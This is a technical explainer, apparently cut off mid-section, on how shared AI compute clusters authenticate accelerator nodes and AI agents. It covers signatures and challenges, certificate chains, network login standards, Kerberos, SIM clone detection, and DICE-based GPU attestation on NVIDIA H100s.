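# Cryptographic identity for AI agents and accelerator nodes in shared deployments

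## Keys, certificates and the parties in a shared deployment

Cryptographic identity is a way of recognising a machine or program by a secret key it can use, rather than by a network address, serial number or name, which another machine can imitate. It matters in AI computing because several organisations often share one pool of accelerators, the graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips that do the arithmetic for AI models. These organisations run AI agents on the pool. An agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out actions, such as calling other services, with little human supervision. Software has to accept or refuse the machines that try to join the pool and the requests that agents send across it, usually with no person watching.

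Most of the methods are decades old and come from ordinary computer networks. They now have to cover both chips, which are physical and hard to copy, and agents, which are software. Anyone with an agent's files can copy it, and an agent can also pass its authority on to other agents.

### The example cluster

The examples from here on use a hypothetical cluster of 64 accelerator nodes. Each node is one server with 8 accelerator chips attached, so the cluster has 512 accelerators. One company owns the cluster, and three tenants, A, B and C, rent time on it. Their agents run at the same time, sometimes on the same node. All the tenants use a few shared services, including a file store and a scheduler that assigns jobs to nodes.

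Two intruders threaten this arrangement. The rogue node is a 65th server that answers on the cluster's network as if it were part of the cluster. If the scheduler accepts it, a tenant's model and data go to a machine whose operator may be able to read them. The copied agent is a duplicate of one of tenant B's legitimate agents, with the same program, instructions and any secrets stored in the original's files, but it runs for another party. If the file store accepts it, that party can read tenant B's files.

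A relying party is one that must decide whether to accept a node or an agent. The cluster has four relationships in which one party relies on another. The owner relies on each node when it sends work there and bills for the result. A tenant relies on the same node but has a harder time verifying it, because the tenant did not buy the machine, cannot physically inspect it, and may not want to take the owner's word for what it is. A service such as the file store relies on the agent that sends it a request. Agents also rely on each other. When tenant A's planning agent asks tenant B's search agent for a result, each must establish what it is communicating with.

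### Signatures and challenges

The basic tool is a key pair, two numbers that a device or program generates together. The private key stays secret. The public key can go to anyone. They serve two operations:

- Sign(private key, message) → signature
- Check(public key, message, signature) → accept or reject

If a single character of the message changes, the check fails, and nobody knows a feasible way to forge an acceptable signature from the public key alone. The difficulty of forgery depends on key size. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the login rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets a minimum of 112 bits of strength for several uses of keys. At that strength, the best known attack needs roughly 2^112 operations, a number with 34 digits.

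A signature has one awkward property for anyone who wants to use it as a login: it stays valid. An eavesdropper who records the signed message "I am node 17" can send it again tomorrow, and the check will succeed again. Temoshok and colleagues accordingly list replay, along with loss of secrecy, among the things that a digital signature does not prevent. The remedy is to make the node sign something that did not exist until a moment ago. When node 17 joins the cluster, the exchange runs like this:

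1. Node 17 opens an encrypted connection to the owner's admission service and sends its certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to node 17.
2. The service generates a random number, r, for this attempt alone, and sends it to the node. This is the challenge.
3. The node signs r together with an identifier of the connection, and returns the signature. This is the response.
4. The service checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, and checks that r is the number it has just sent.
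5. The service checks the certificate, following its issuers upwards to a key that the owner already accepts.

NIST's *Entity Authentication Using Public Key Cryptography* (1997) made an exchange of this kind a US federal standard, citing the advantage that the two sides never have to share a secret. *Entity authentication and symmetric key establishment protocols* (Preneel, 2023) contrasts this with one-time codes computed from the clock and a shared key. Those codes also defeat an eavesdropper, but the party checking them must hold the same secret as the sender, whereas checking a signature requires only the public key. A thief who steals the admission service's list of 64 public keys therefore can't use it to impersonate any of the nodes.

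The number r has to be unpredictable as well as new. Temoshok and colleagues distinguish a nonce, a value that never repeats under the same key, from a random challenge, which nobody can guess beforehand. A counter would qualify as a nonce, but if the service used one, an intruder who controlled node 17 for an hour could have it sign the next ten thousand values, take the signatures away, and log in as node 17 for weeks. Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe the same attack with timestamps in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an internet standard for protecting access tokens. Malicious code signs proofs dated in the future and sends them elsewhere for later use. Their remedy is a value chosen by the server that the attacker cannot predict.

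Signing the connection identifier in step 3 stops an impostor who poses as the admission service, passes the real service's challenge on to node 17, and forwards the answer as his own. Node 17 signs the identifier of its connection to the impostor, but the real service expects a different one, so the check fails. The check doesn't protect against a node whose operator is willing to sign whatever an accomplice sends.

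In the exchange above, only the node identifies itself. A node that accepts jobs from a false admission service is also at risk, so the service should identify itself to the node. Temoshok and colleagues require the same of any service that authenticates its users.

### Certificates and the root

Step 5 matters because a signature that checks against a public key shows nothing about node 17 unless there is some reason to think that the key is node 17's. The certificate supplies that reason. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) defines the format that most of the internet uses. A certificate in this format holds the subject's name and public key, the issuer's name, a serial number and a validity period, and the issuer signs all of it. It contains no secret, so anyone can copy node 17's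 certificate and present it, and doing so proves nothing until the signature in step 3 arrives.

The issuer's signature raises the same question one level up: whose key made it? A relying party starts out with only a few issuers' keys that it has reason to accept, so it often has to follow a chain. In the example cluster the owner keeps a root key locked away and uses it to certify an everyday issuing key, and the everyday key certifies the nodes. The chain for node 17 then has two certificates below the root. Cooper and colleagues give the conditions for a chain of n certificates:

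- the root issued certificate 1;
- the subject of each certificate is the issuer of the next;
- certificate n is the one in question;
- every certificate was valid at the time of the check.

At each link, the software also checks the signature using the public key from the link above. These checks are mechanical, so two implementations given the same inputs should reach the same answer.

The root is the exception because no other certificate authenticates it. Cooper and colleagues say that the checking software trusts the root because it arrived by "some trustworthy out-of-band procedure", for instance an engineer installing it by hand, and they call the choice of root a matter of policy. In a shared cluster, a tenant who accepts the owner's root will accept every machine that the owner certifies, including one that the owner has tampered with. A tenant worried about this needs a different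 root, such as the chip manufacturer's, and a signed report from the device about what it is running (attestation, which a later section explains).

Certificates have two weaknesses under the same standard. The first is that the issuer may have checked little before signing. Cooper and colleagues allow an issuer to rely on a challenge and response, on seeing the private key itself, or simply on the subject's own assertion, so a chain can pass every mechanical test and end in a name that nobody verified. The second is that revocation can take effect late. If someone steals node 17's key, the issuer can revoke the certificate (declare it invalid before its expiry date), commonly by adding its serial number to a published list. Issuers publish new lists hourly, daily or weekly, and until the next one appears, a relying party may go on accepting the stolen key. An online status service shortens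 the delay, but the relying party then has to trust that service as well.

### What a successful answer proves

If every step succeeds, someone able to use this private key has answered this challenge. The answer is recent because r was fresh. The chain gives weaker evidence that the matching public key belongs to node 17, because an issuer under the chosen root once stated that it does and the service has found no revocation.

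Neither fact establishes that node 17 is at the other end. A thief may have copied the key, or its holder may have lent it out. Temoshok and colleagues say that their rules protect against theft but not against willing disclosure, and that "very few technical controls" can detect such sharing. The key may also be where it belongs while malicious code on the machine uses it to obtain signatures. Fett and colleagues consider this case for code running inside a web application and conclude that their protocol most likely has no feasible defence except keeping such code out.

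Hardware helps prevent keys from being copied. Temoshok and colleagues call a key non-exportable if a separate chip or protected processor generates, stores and uses it, so that ordinary software on the machine can request a signature but cannot read the key. They require non-exportable keys at their highest level of assurance. Hijacking remains a problem because malicious code only needs to request a signature. Their guidelines partly address this for human users by requiring a deliberate act, such as pressing a button on the device, before it signs, but an agent running unattended has nobody to press the button.

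The right agent, holding the right key, may be acting on instructions that an attacker inserted into a document it read, so a correct answer to a cryptographic challenge doesn't show why the agent is acting.

### Bearer secrets and proof of possession

Much software skips the challenge and uses a bearer secret, which works for whoever holds it: a password, a token, or an API key (a long string that a program sends with each request). *OAuth 2.0 Proof-of-Possession (PoP) Security Architecture* (Hunt, Richer and colleagues, 2015) describes bearer tokens this way for OAuth, the common standard by which a program obtains limited access to a service.

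Using a bearer secret means sending it to the service. If tenant B's agent sends the same API key to the file store and to a search service, then a dishonest operator of the search service, or anyone who finds the key in a log, can read tenant B's files. With a private key, the agent signs a fresh challenge without sending the key, so the service receives nothing it could present elsewhere. This kind of signature is called proof of possession.

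A key pair and a token can work together. In Fett and colleagues' scheme, the agent generates a key pair and signs its request for a token, and the issuing server ties the token to the public key. The agent then sends the token with each later request, along with a new signature covering the request type, the destination address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token. The receiving service checks that the key behind the signature matches the key tied to the token, so it can reject someone who has stolen only the token.

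The agent chose its own key and no issuer has vouched for it, so the signature alone, as Fett and colleagues note, "is not an authentication or access control mechanism". It shows that whoever uses the token now can use the same key as whoever obtained it. Identifying the agent as tenant B's requires a certificate or some other record connecting the key with a name.

Many agents have no key of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) quotes second-hand figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. I would rely on the general pattern but not the exact percentages. In the example cluster, if tenant B's twelve agents all use one API key, the file store cannot distinguish them from each other or from the copied agent. Cancelling the key stops the copy, but it also stops all twelve originals.

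### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Letting an agent into a shared deployment involves three decisions, and a system can get any one of them wrong even if it gets the other two right.

*Identification* means determining which agent or node a request concerns. For example, a request might reach the file store labelled "tenant B, indexer 3". Anyone can put this label on a request. The label is an identifier, which Temoshok and colleagues define as data associated with one entity within a given context and never assigned to another entity in that context.

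*Authentication* checks that the label belongs to the agent presenting it. The file store sends a challenge, and the agent signs it with the private key that matches the certificate for indexer 3.

*Authorisation* is the decision about what the agent may do. The file store checks its rules, finds that indexer 3 may read tenant B's documents but not delete them, and refuses a request to delete them even if the signature is valid. If an administrator had carelessly given indexer 3 permission to delete everything, authentication would not prevent it from doing so.

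For AI agents, all three are still unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper open for public comment until April 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and whether it should depend on particular hardware. They also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to grant it the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The first stage of their project covers only agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. In the example cluster, tenant A's agents are external to tenants B and C, so the first stage does not cover requests from one tenant's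 agent to another's.

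## How existing networks authenticate machines

Office and campus networks already face the rogue-node problem, because anyone who can reach a network socket can plug a machine into it. The owner of the example cluster could authenticate its 64 nodes with almost the same methods these networks use. The methods suit agents less well, because they assume things about a machine that are not true of a program.

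### Joining a wired network

The main standard for admitting machines to a wired network is 802.1X, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). An 802.1X login involves the joining machine, the switch it is plugged into, and an authentication server that applies the owner's rules. According to Nokia's network equipment manual *802.1x basics*, the switch only passes messages between the machine and the server. It doesn't check the machine's credentials itself.

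IEEE (2020) divides each socket on the switch into two logical ports. The uncontrolled port carries login messages. The controlled port carries everything else and stays closed until the login succeeds. The owner chooses the login method, and a common choice is EAP-TLS. It runs the opening exchange of TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, inside the messages of a general login framework called the Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP). Preuß Mattsson and Sethi (2022), in *EAP-TLS 1.3*, specify how it works with version 1.3 of TLS. For node 17, a successful login runs like this:

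1. An engineer connects the cable, and the switch asks for an identity over the uncontrolled port.
2. Node 17 answers with the name of the network it wants to join and leaves out its own name.
3. The authentication server starts TLS. Node 17 sends a random number and a temporary public key that it generated for this login.
4. The server replies with its own random number and temporary key, its certificate, a signature, and a request for the node's certificate.
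5. Node 17 checks that the server's certificate leads to a root it already holds and contains the expected server name. It then sends its own certificate and signature.
6. The server checks the signature, the chain, and the revocation status of every certificate below the root. It looks up what node 17 may do.
7. The server sends an encrypted confirmation. Once node 17 acknowledges it, the server reports success to the switch.
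8. The switch opens the controlled port, with any limits the server has set, such as confining node 17 to one part of the network.

Each signature covers the exchange up to that point, including the random numbers and temporary keys. It therefore serves the same purposes as the challenge r and the connection identifier in the simpler exchange described earlier.

Anyone can forge the name in step 2, so Preuß Mattsson and Sethi forbid its use for authorisation or billing. Checking the server name in step 5 matters most when the root belongs to a public certificate issuer, because almost anyone can get a certificate from one, and a node that skipped the check would accept almost any server. The confirmation in step 7, a single encrypted byte, is needed because EAP's own success message is unprotected and an attacker could fake it.

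Node 17 cannot look up whether the server's certificate has been revoked because it has no network connection yet. The usual remedy is for the server to attach a recent signed statement of the certificate's status. Without that statement, the node has to check the certificate as soon as it connects and should hold back other traffic until the check is complete.

Letting a node reconnect without a full login can also delay the effect of revocation. After a full login, the server gives node 17 a ticket that lets it rejoin for up to seven days without presenting its certificate again. Preuß Mattsson and Sethi allow the server to repeat the revocation check when the node uses the ticket, but don't require it. If the owner revokes node 17's certificate on Monday, a server that skips the repeat check could readmit the node on Thursday.

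### Riding on an open port

Suppose an intruder puts a hub, which repeats all traffic to every cable, between node 17 and the switch. After node 17 logs in, the intruder sends traffic under node 17's hardware address, since most network cards let users change the address they send from. The login checked node 17's key once, and nothing in the later traffic depends on that key. The switch forwards the intruder's traffic because the port is open and the address matches node 17's.

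Under IEEE's standard, login alone is enough only where the cable is physically secure. Elsewhere, the login should also produce keys that protect the traffic. IEEE concedes that a version without this protection is widely used on shared links and doesn't meet the standard's security requirements.

The protection on wired networks is MACsec, a companion standard that can encrypt every frame (the unit of data on a local network). ISO/IEC/IEEE (2020) list its services as confidentiality, integrity and proof of where the data came from. It ties traffic to the login as follows:

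1. The EAP-TLS exchange leaves node 17 and the authentication server with the same 128 bytes of secret material. The first 64 bytes are the master session key, which the server passes to the switch.
2. Node 17 and the switch prove to each other that they hold a key derived from it, and agree on keys for the traffic.
3. The sender adds a check value, computed with a traffic key, to each frame. The receiver discards any frame whose check value is wrong.

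The intruder on the hub saw the whole login but can't compute the keys, because the private halves of the temporary keys were never sent over the cable. The frames he sends fail the check, and if encryption is on, he can't read node 17's frames.

MACsec protects one link at a time. The switch decrypts each frame before passing it on, so MACsec does little for a tenant who distrusts the owner. Node 17 can also use its own valid key to forward traffic for a machine hidden behind it. Many AI clusters connect their accelerators with InfiniBand or NVLink, which are not IEEE 802 networks, so neither 802.1X nor MACsec covers that traffic.

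### The maker's certificate and the owner's

The login assumed that node 17 already had a certificate. IEEE 802.1AR (2018) calls installing the first credential a chicken-and-egg problem, because a machine needs a credential to join the network safely, but an engineer would like to use the network to install it. Setting up each machine by hand before deployment works but is expensive.

A device's maker installs an initial device identifier (IDevID), which consists of a private key, a certificate for it, and the chain leading up to the maker's root. The owner can then add one or more local device identifiers (LDevIDs). Pfaff explains in *Secure Device Identity Profile* that the maker's certificate describes the device as it left production, so it can't contain a network name or address that the owner assigns later. An LDevID's certificate can include these details and record what the owner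 permits the device to do.

The maker's certificate shows which company made a device, but not whether the device belongs in this cluster. IEEE suggests using sales records to check that. The maker lists the identities of all 64 servers on the bill of sale, and the owner enters them in a database before delivery. When node 17 first connects, the owner's system checks its IDevID against the list and issues it an LDevID. A 65th server from the same production line also has a genuine IDevID, but the system refuses it because it isn't on the list.

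IEEE intends the maker's certificate to last as long as the device, and recommends an expiry date of 31 December 9999. The maker doesn't have to publish a revocation list. The standard uses RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently large quantum computer would break, so the certificate could remain valid long after its key stops being secure. IEEE's *P802.1AR-2018-Rev* describes a maintenance revision that had reached a first draft by October 2025.

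802.1AR allows a device's key to be kept either in memory that the maker can write only once or in ordinary storage protected by the operating system, so the key may not be in tamper-resistant hardware. The maker must disclose how it protects the key, and IEEE warns that a device can meet the standard without being secure. A device must not let a remote party use its signing function, because that party could then answer challenges as the device. If only software enforces this rule, someone who controls the software can break it.

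If a private key leaks, whoever obtains it can build a clone that passes every check. IEEE's remedy is to keep a list of enrolled public keys and let each device enrol only once. If node 17 has already enrolled, a clone of it that applies for a local certificate is refused because its public key is on the list. If the clone applies first, the genuine node is refused instead, which at least alerts the owner.

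This remedy has a gap if the local certificate reuses the maker's key, which the IEEE standard allows in order to accommodate cheap devices that can't generate keys. A thief who has the maker's key can then log in as node 17 without enrolling. He needs only a copy of node 17's local certificate, which isn't secret. An owner who relies on the enrolment list should have each node generate a separate key for its local certificate.

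### Mutual TLS between servers

EAP-TLS and MACsec get node 17 onto the network, but the file store must still identify the program calling it. In mutual TLS, the caller and the service each present a certificate and sign the exchange, much as in steps 3 to 6 of the network login. On an ordinary website, only the server does this.

The resulting encrypted connection runs from one program to the other, so the switches in between can't read the traffic. The certificates usually name a service or a server. SPIFFE, covered in a later section, extends them to individual pieces of running software. The private key often sits in a file or in memory, where an intruder can copy it, so many operators limit the damage by issuing certificates that last hours or days.

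Mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of each connection. Many large services use a proxy that accepts the connection, checks the caller's certificate, and forwards the request with the caller's name attached. The service behind the proxy has to trust that the name is correct. A similar problem arises if tenant A's planning agent asks tenant B's search agent to fetch a file. The file store receives the search agent's certificate, but the handshake contains no record that the request came from the planning agent.

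### Kerberos tickets

Kerberos, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the 1980s and which Windows business networks still use, works mainly with shared secrets instead of certificates. A central server, the key distribution centre, shares a different secret key with every user and service. If the example cluster used it, indexer 3 would reach the file store like this:

1. Indexer 3 proves to the centre that it knows its own key, usually by encrypting the current time with it. The centre returns a general ticket for requesting other tickets.
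2. Indexer 3 uses the general ticket to ask for access to the file store. The centre creates a new session key, S, and returns it with a ticket for the file store.
3. Indexer 3 sends the file store the ticket and a freshly made authenticator.
4. The file store decrypts the ticket, finds S inside, and uses S to open the authenticator. It checks that the names match and that the time is within a few minutes of its own clock.

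The two items in step 3 have this form:

- ticket = Encrypt(file store's key, [indexer 3, S, expiry time])
- authenticator = Encrypt(S, [indexer 3, current time])

Indexer 3 can't alter the ticket because it doesn't have the file store's key. The file store can verify that the ticket came from the centre because only the centre shares that key. It doesn't need to contact the centre, which makes the system fast but tickets hard to revoke. A thief who copies both the ticket and S from a machine's memory can use them until the ticket expires, by default after ten hours in Microsoft's version. The centre is a more serious target because a thief could use the secrets in its database to impersonate anyone.

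A job that runs for weeks will outlast its ticket, so operators commonly give it a file containing its long-term key, which lets it request new tickets unattended. Anyone who can read the file can copy the job's identity.

Kerberos has a built-in way to pass on authority. If the centre has marked indexer 3's general ticket as forwardable, indexer 3 can obtain a new one and send it, with its session key, to a helper program on another node. The helper can then request tickets in indexer 3's name. A flag on those tickets shows the file store that forwarding took place, but in the basic protocol the name on them is still indexer 3's, so the file store's log doesn't show which helper acted.

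A forwarded general ticket also gives the helper access to every service that indexer 3 can reach. An intruder who takes over a busy helper gains the access of everyone who has forwarded a ticket to it. A narrower ticket covers a single service, and Microsoft added a scheme in which an administrator lists the services that a helper may contact on behalf of others.

### SIM cards and clones

A mobile phone's SIM card holds a secret key, K, and the operator keeps a copy. Since the third generation of mobile networks, the card and the network have authenticated each other. The network sends a random number r, a disguised sequence number n, and a check value computed from K, r and n. The card recomputes the check value, and a match shows that the challenge came from someone who knows K. The card then checks that n is higher than the numbers it has already accepted, and returns an answer computed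 from K and r.

The sequence number stops a false base station from replaying an old challenge, and the operator can also use it to detect a cloned card. Suppose the operator's records show a correct answer to challenge 120. To test for a clone, the operator sends the card a challenge with an old sequence number. The card rejects it and, as the protocol requires, reports the highest number it has accepted. If it reports 97, another card with the same key must have answered challenge 120.

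Routine use doesn't trigger this alarm. The operator's counter only goes up, so the original and the clone both accept each new number and keep working. The operator has to compare the records to discover the clone.

Cloning has happened in practice. In 1998 Marc Briceno, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner recovered the secret key from a second-generation SIM, which was not designed to reveal it, by sending the card many chosen challenges and exploiting a weakness in its authentication algorithm.

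SIMs also let one network authenticate another's subscribers. In third- and fourth-generation networks, when a subscriber travels, the home operator sends the foreign network a batch of challenges with the expected answers, so the foreign network can authenticate the card without learning K. The subscriber has no comparable way to pass on authority. He can share his connection with a laptop, but the operator still sees only his SIM.

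### The systems compared

| System | What is named | Where the key lives | Who vouches for it | If someone copies the key | How authority can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 802.1AR maker's certificate | A device as manufactured | In the device, in hardware or guarded storage | The maker | The clone passes as genuine; an enrolment list may catch it | It can't, but the owner can issue a local certificate on the strength of it |
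| 802.1AR owner's certificate, used with EAP-TLS | A device on one network | In the device | The owner | The clone can log in until expiry or revocation | No built-in way |
| MACsec | An admitted device's link | In the device and the switch | The login that produced the key | The thief can read or forge traffic until the key changes | No built-in way, though a device can forward others' traffic |
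| Mutual TLS | A server or service | Often in a file or memory | An issuer that the other side accepts | The copy works until expiry or revocation | No built-in way; a go-between appears under its own name |
| Kerberos | A user, machine or service | With its holder and at the centre | The key distribution centre | A copied ticket and session key work until expiry; a long-term key works until someone changes it | Forwarded tickets; the helper acts under the original name |
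| SIM | A subscription | In the card and with the operator | The operator | Both cards work; sequence numbers can reveal the clone | The operator can let another network do the checking; the subscriber can't delegate |

### What carries over to accelerators and agents

Most of these systems suit an accelerator node fairly well. A server is one physical object that stays in service for years, and one company buys, enrols and retires it, so it is worth installing a key at the factory and keeping a record of each unit. Because each server is a single object, a copied key is also a warning sign, for example if node 17's key turns up in two racks at once.

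The IEEE standard fits less well inside the server. It allows one device to contain several others, each with its own identity, but does not specify which identity should represent the whole. When node 17 logs in with a certificate for the server, the certificate gives the switch no information about the 8 accelerators inside, so someone could have replaced one or loaded altered firmware onto it without the login revealing the change. Having a single owner also does not solve the problem for tenants A, B and C, who rely on the machine but did not enroll it.

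Agents break more of the assumptions. No factory installs a key in an agent, and its files can move from node to node. Tenant B might start 200 copies of an indexing agent in a minute and stop them all before the next revocation list comes out. Tenant B may also intend to run two copies at once, so a duplicate agent isn't a sign of theft the way a duplicate SIM or server is.

Agents also routinely hand work to one another. Of the systems in the table, only Kerberos lets the caller itself pass on its authority, and in the basic protocol the helper then acts under the caller's name. If tenant A's planning agent sends a search agent to the file store, the file store needs both agents' names to limit what the search agent does and trace any damage to the right program.

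## How an accelerator proves what it is

Tenant A is about to load a valuable model into the memory of node 17's accelerators. The network login authenticated only the server, so the tenant needs evidence from the accelerators themselves.

### Which chip, and in what state

Device identity shows which chip this is, using a key inside the chip and a certificate from its maker, as under 802.1AR. Attestation shows what state the chip is in, using a signed report from the chip that lists its settings and the firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs it) it has loaded. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft standard from an industry body, allows attestation to cover identity as well, but a chip can pass either check without passing the other.

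If an intruder loads altered firmware onto a genuine accelerator, the chip may still be able to sign a challenge with its own key. That signature establishes the chip's identity despite the altered firmware. If a maker puts the same signing key into 10,000 chips, a report signed with that key can show that some genuine chip is running approved firmware. But the owner can't tell which chip sent the report, or reject one stolen chip without rejecting the other 9,999.

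### The secret from the factory

A chip's identity can start as a secret random number. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, guidance from a Google project for embedded software, asks for at least 256 bits and describes three ways to install it:

- *Generated outside the chip.* A controlled facility generates the secret and a certificate in advance. The factory writes both to the device, and the maker destroys its copy of the secret. The factory doesn't need its own certificate-issuing key, but buyers have to trust that the maker really destroyed the copy.
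- *Generated partly inside the chip.* The chip combines its own randomness with a random number from the factory. It outputs only a public key, which an issuer at the factory certifies.
- *Certified on demand.* The chip again combines the two sources of randomness, but the maker keeps only a hash of the public key. An online issuer creates the certificate later, when someone requests it.

A device that missed this step uses a secret of all zeros, so anyone could calculate its keys. Pigweed therefore has the factory check that a zero secret doesn't reproduce the device's results.

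NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on the H100, a data-centre GPU, during manufacture, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They reconstructed the H100's security system from driver code, intercepted messages, patents and NVIDIA's publications. Parts of their account are inference because the GPU's firmware is mostly closed.

### Turning firmware into a key

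A fixed key identifies a chip but stays the same whatever firmware the chip loads. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) makes the key depend on the firmware too. The engine is a small piece of trusted code or circuitry that runs first when the chip starts. Under the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), it combines the chip's secret, U, with a hash of the first code it will start. The standard offers two formulas:

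- s₁ = H(U || H(code)), where || means joining two values end to end
- s₁ = HMAC(U, H(code)), where HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key

Nobody can feasibly work back from s₁ to U. The second formula protects U better.

The step can repeat for each later piece of code, with the newest secret in place of U. Take a chip that starts a bootloader, which in turn starts the main firmware. Writing F for the one-way function:

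- s₁ = F(U, H(bootloader))
- s₂ = F(s₁, H(main firmware))

The sequence runs like this:

1. At reset, the engine reads U, hashes the bootloader and computes s₁.
2. It derives one key pair from U and another from s₁. With the private key from U, it signs a certificate for the public key from s₁. The certificate includes the bootloader's hash.
3. The engine erases the private key that came from U, blocks access to U until the next reset, and starts the bootloader with s₁.
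4. The bootloader hashes the main firmware, computes s₂, and signs a certificate for the key pair derived from s₂.
5. The bootloader erases s₁ or puts it out of reach, and starts the main firmware with s₂.

The maker has already certified the public key derived from U, so a verifier can follow the certificates from the maker to the main firmware. Any change alters the secrets that come after it:

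| Change | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same |
| Altered main firmware | Same | Different |
| Altered bootloader | Different | Different |
| Same code on another chip | Different | Different |

Altered main firmware can't compute the old s₂, because it never has access to s₁. An altered bootloader could put a false hash for the main firmware into its certificate, but the engine has already certified the bootloader's own hash, which reveals the alteration. Pigweed also feeds the chip's settings into the calculation, so switching to debug mode changes the key even if the code stays the same.

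Some failures leave the keys unchanged. DICE hashes code when it loads, so an attacker who later exploits a bug in approved firmware can use s₂ to sign as that firmware would. Patching the main firmware produces a new s₂, which locks him out unless he has s₁. With s₁, he can hash the patched firmware and calculate the new s₂. DICE also doesn't measure updates to the engine. The Trusted Computing Group says that users must trust the manufacturer's process for making them.

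NVIDIA uses DICE-compliant certificates in its external roots of trust, which are security controllers outside the chips they protect (NVIDIA, 2026). Gu and colleagues describe a similar process in the H100, which combines a secret fused into the chip with firmware measurements at startup to produce an attestation key pair.

### One GPU attestation from start to finish

Tenant A has a virtual machine on node 17 with one H100 attached. Inside the machine runs a verifier, the program that checks the GPU's report. It needs five certificates:

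| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key from this startup | The GPU |
| Device identity | The key fused into this GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The NVIDIA issuer that certifies individual GPUs | NVIDIA's driver |
| Model | The issuer one level higher | NVIDIA's driver |
| Root | Itself | NVIDIA's driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

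The device identity key signs the attestation certificate, which links this morning's firmware-dependent key to the permanent one. The check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier collects the certificates and replaces the root with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a false root and a complete false chain beneath it.
2. It checks the signatures up to the root and asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
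3. It generates a nonce, here a fresh random number, and asks the GPU for a report.
4. The GPU returns the nonce, 64 measurement records, and identifiers for its driver and its VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU). It signs all of this with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks that the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report.
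6. It downloads two reference manifests from NVIDIA, one for that driver version and one for that VBIOS version. These are signed lists of expected hashes, and each has its own certificate chain to check.
7. It compares the measurements with the expected values. If one differs, the check fails.
8. If everything passes, the tenant can set the GPU to its ready state and start work.

Step 2 relies on a server's reply, and an attacker on the network might replay one from before a revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the findings its verifier can return, therefore includes whether the status reply contained a fresh nonce of its own. It also includes whether secure boot is on (so that the GPU runs only signed firmware) and whether debugging is enabled. Tenant A should refuse a GPU with debugging enabled, because debugging tools are designed to look inside a running chip.

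NVIDIA can also revoke the certificates behind the reference manifests. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a revoked certificate means that the driver or VBIOS version is no longer usable. This lets NVIDIA withdraw firmware with a known flaw even though its hash still matches the published value.

Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's patents describe one security processor inside the GPU producing the report, while a talk by NVIDIA engineers describes another. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the protected part of the GPU. An outsider still can't inspect the code that takes the measurements.

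### Who fills which role

RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, gives standard names to the parties. The GPU is the attester, and its signed report is the evidence. The verifier turns the evidence into an attestation result, and tenant A, the relying party, decides what to do with it. The verifier checks the evidence against material from an endorser, which vouches for the device, here with certificates, and a reference value provider, which publishes the expected measurements.

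The standard separates the verifier from the relying party because checking evidence is hard. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024), a draft format for reference values, calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to do this. In the standard's background-check model, the relying party passes the evidence to a verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and presents it to each relying party. The passport model suits a GPU that has to satisfy several services, but an hour-old result gives a service no information about the GPU's state since then.

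NVIDIA is both endorser and reference value provider for the H100. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a choice between verifier software that the tenant runs and a remote NVIDIA service that returns a signed result. A tenant who chooses the remote service relies on NVIDIA to certify the device, define its correct state and judge whether it is in that state. A tenant who runs the verifier locally still relies on NVIDIA for the first two.

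### From a report to a protected connection

A report doesn't protect any data. Tenant A's model still has to cross the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU, where the owner's software or someone with physical access could read or change it.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) covers both the report and the connection. It gives the components of a server a common way to request each other's certificates and signed measurements and to agree on encryption keys. In tenant A's case, the NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine makes the requests and a processor in the GPU answers. The two agree on a master secret, and Gu and colleagues list 44 keys derived from it. The keys cover different kinds and directions of traffic, and 32 of them protect the GPU's copy engines, which move data in and out of its memory.

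Encrypted data passes through a buffer in ordinary memory that the owner's host can see. Gu and colleagues found that in this buffer, the driver's commands to one GPU processor were encrypted but most of the information about the command queue was not. A hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop commands it can't read by changing the queue's position markers. A GPU running the firmware that NVIDIA approved can therefore still have this weakness.

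A server can also use such exchanges to check its own parts. In a design from the Open Compute Project, which publishes open hardware designs for data centres, the server lists its devices, collects measurements from each, checks the certificates and signatures, and accepts the device or decides on a remedy. On node 17, this check would detect an accelerator with altered firmware, but Tenant A would still be relying on the owner's server to report the true result.

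### The host's own report

A server needs to account for its CPU and operating system as well. The older tool for this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found on many motherboards. As node 17 starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM adds it to a register:

- new register value = H(old register value || hash of the next piece)

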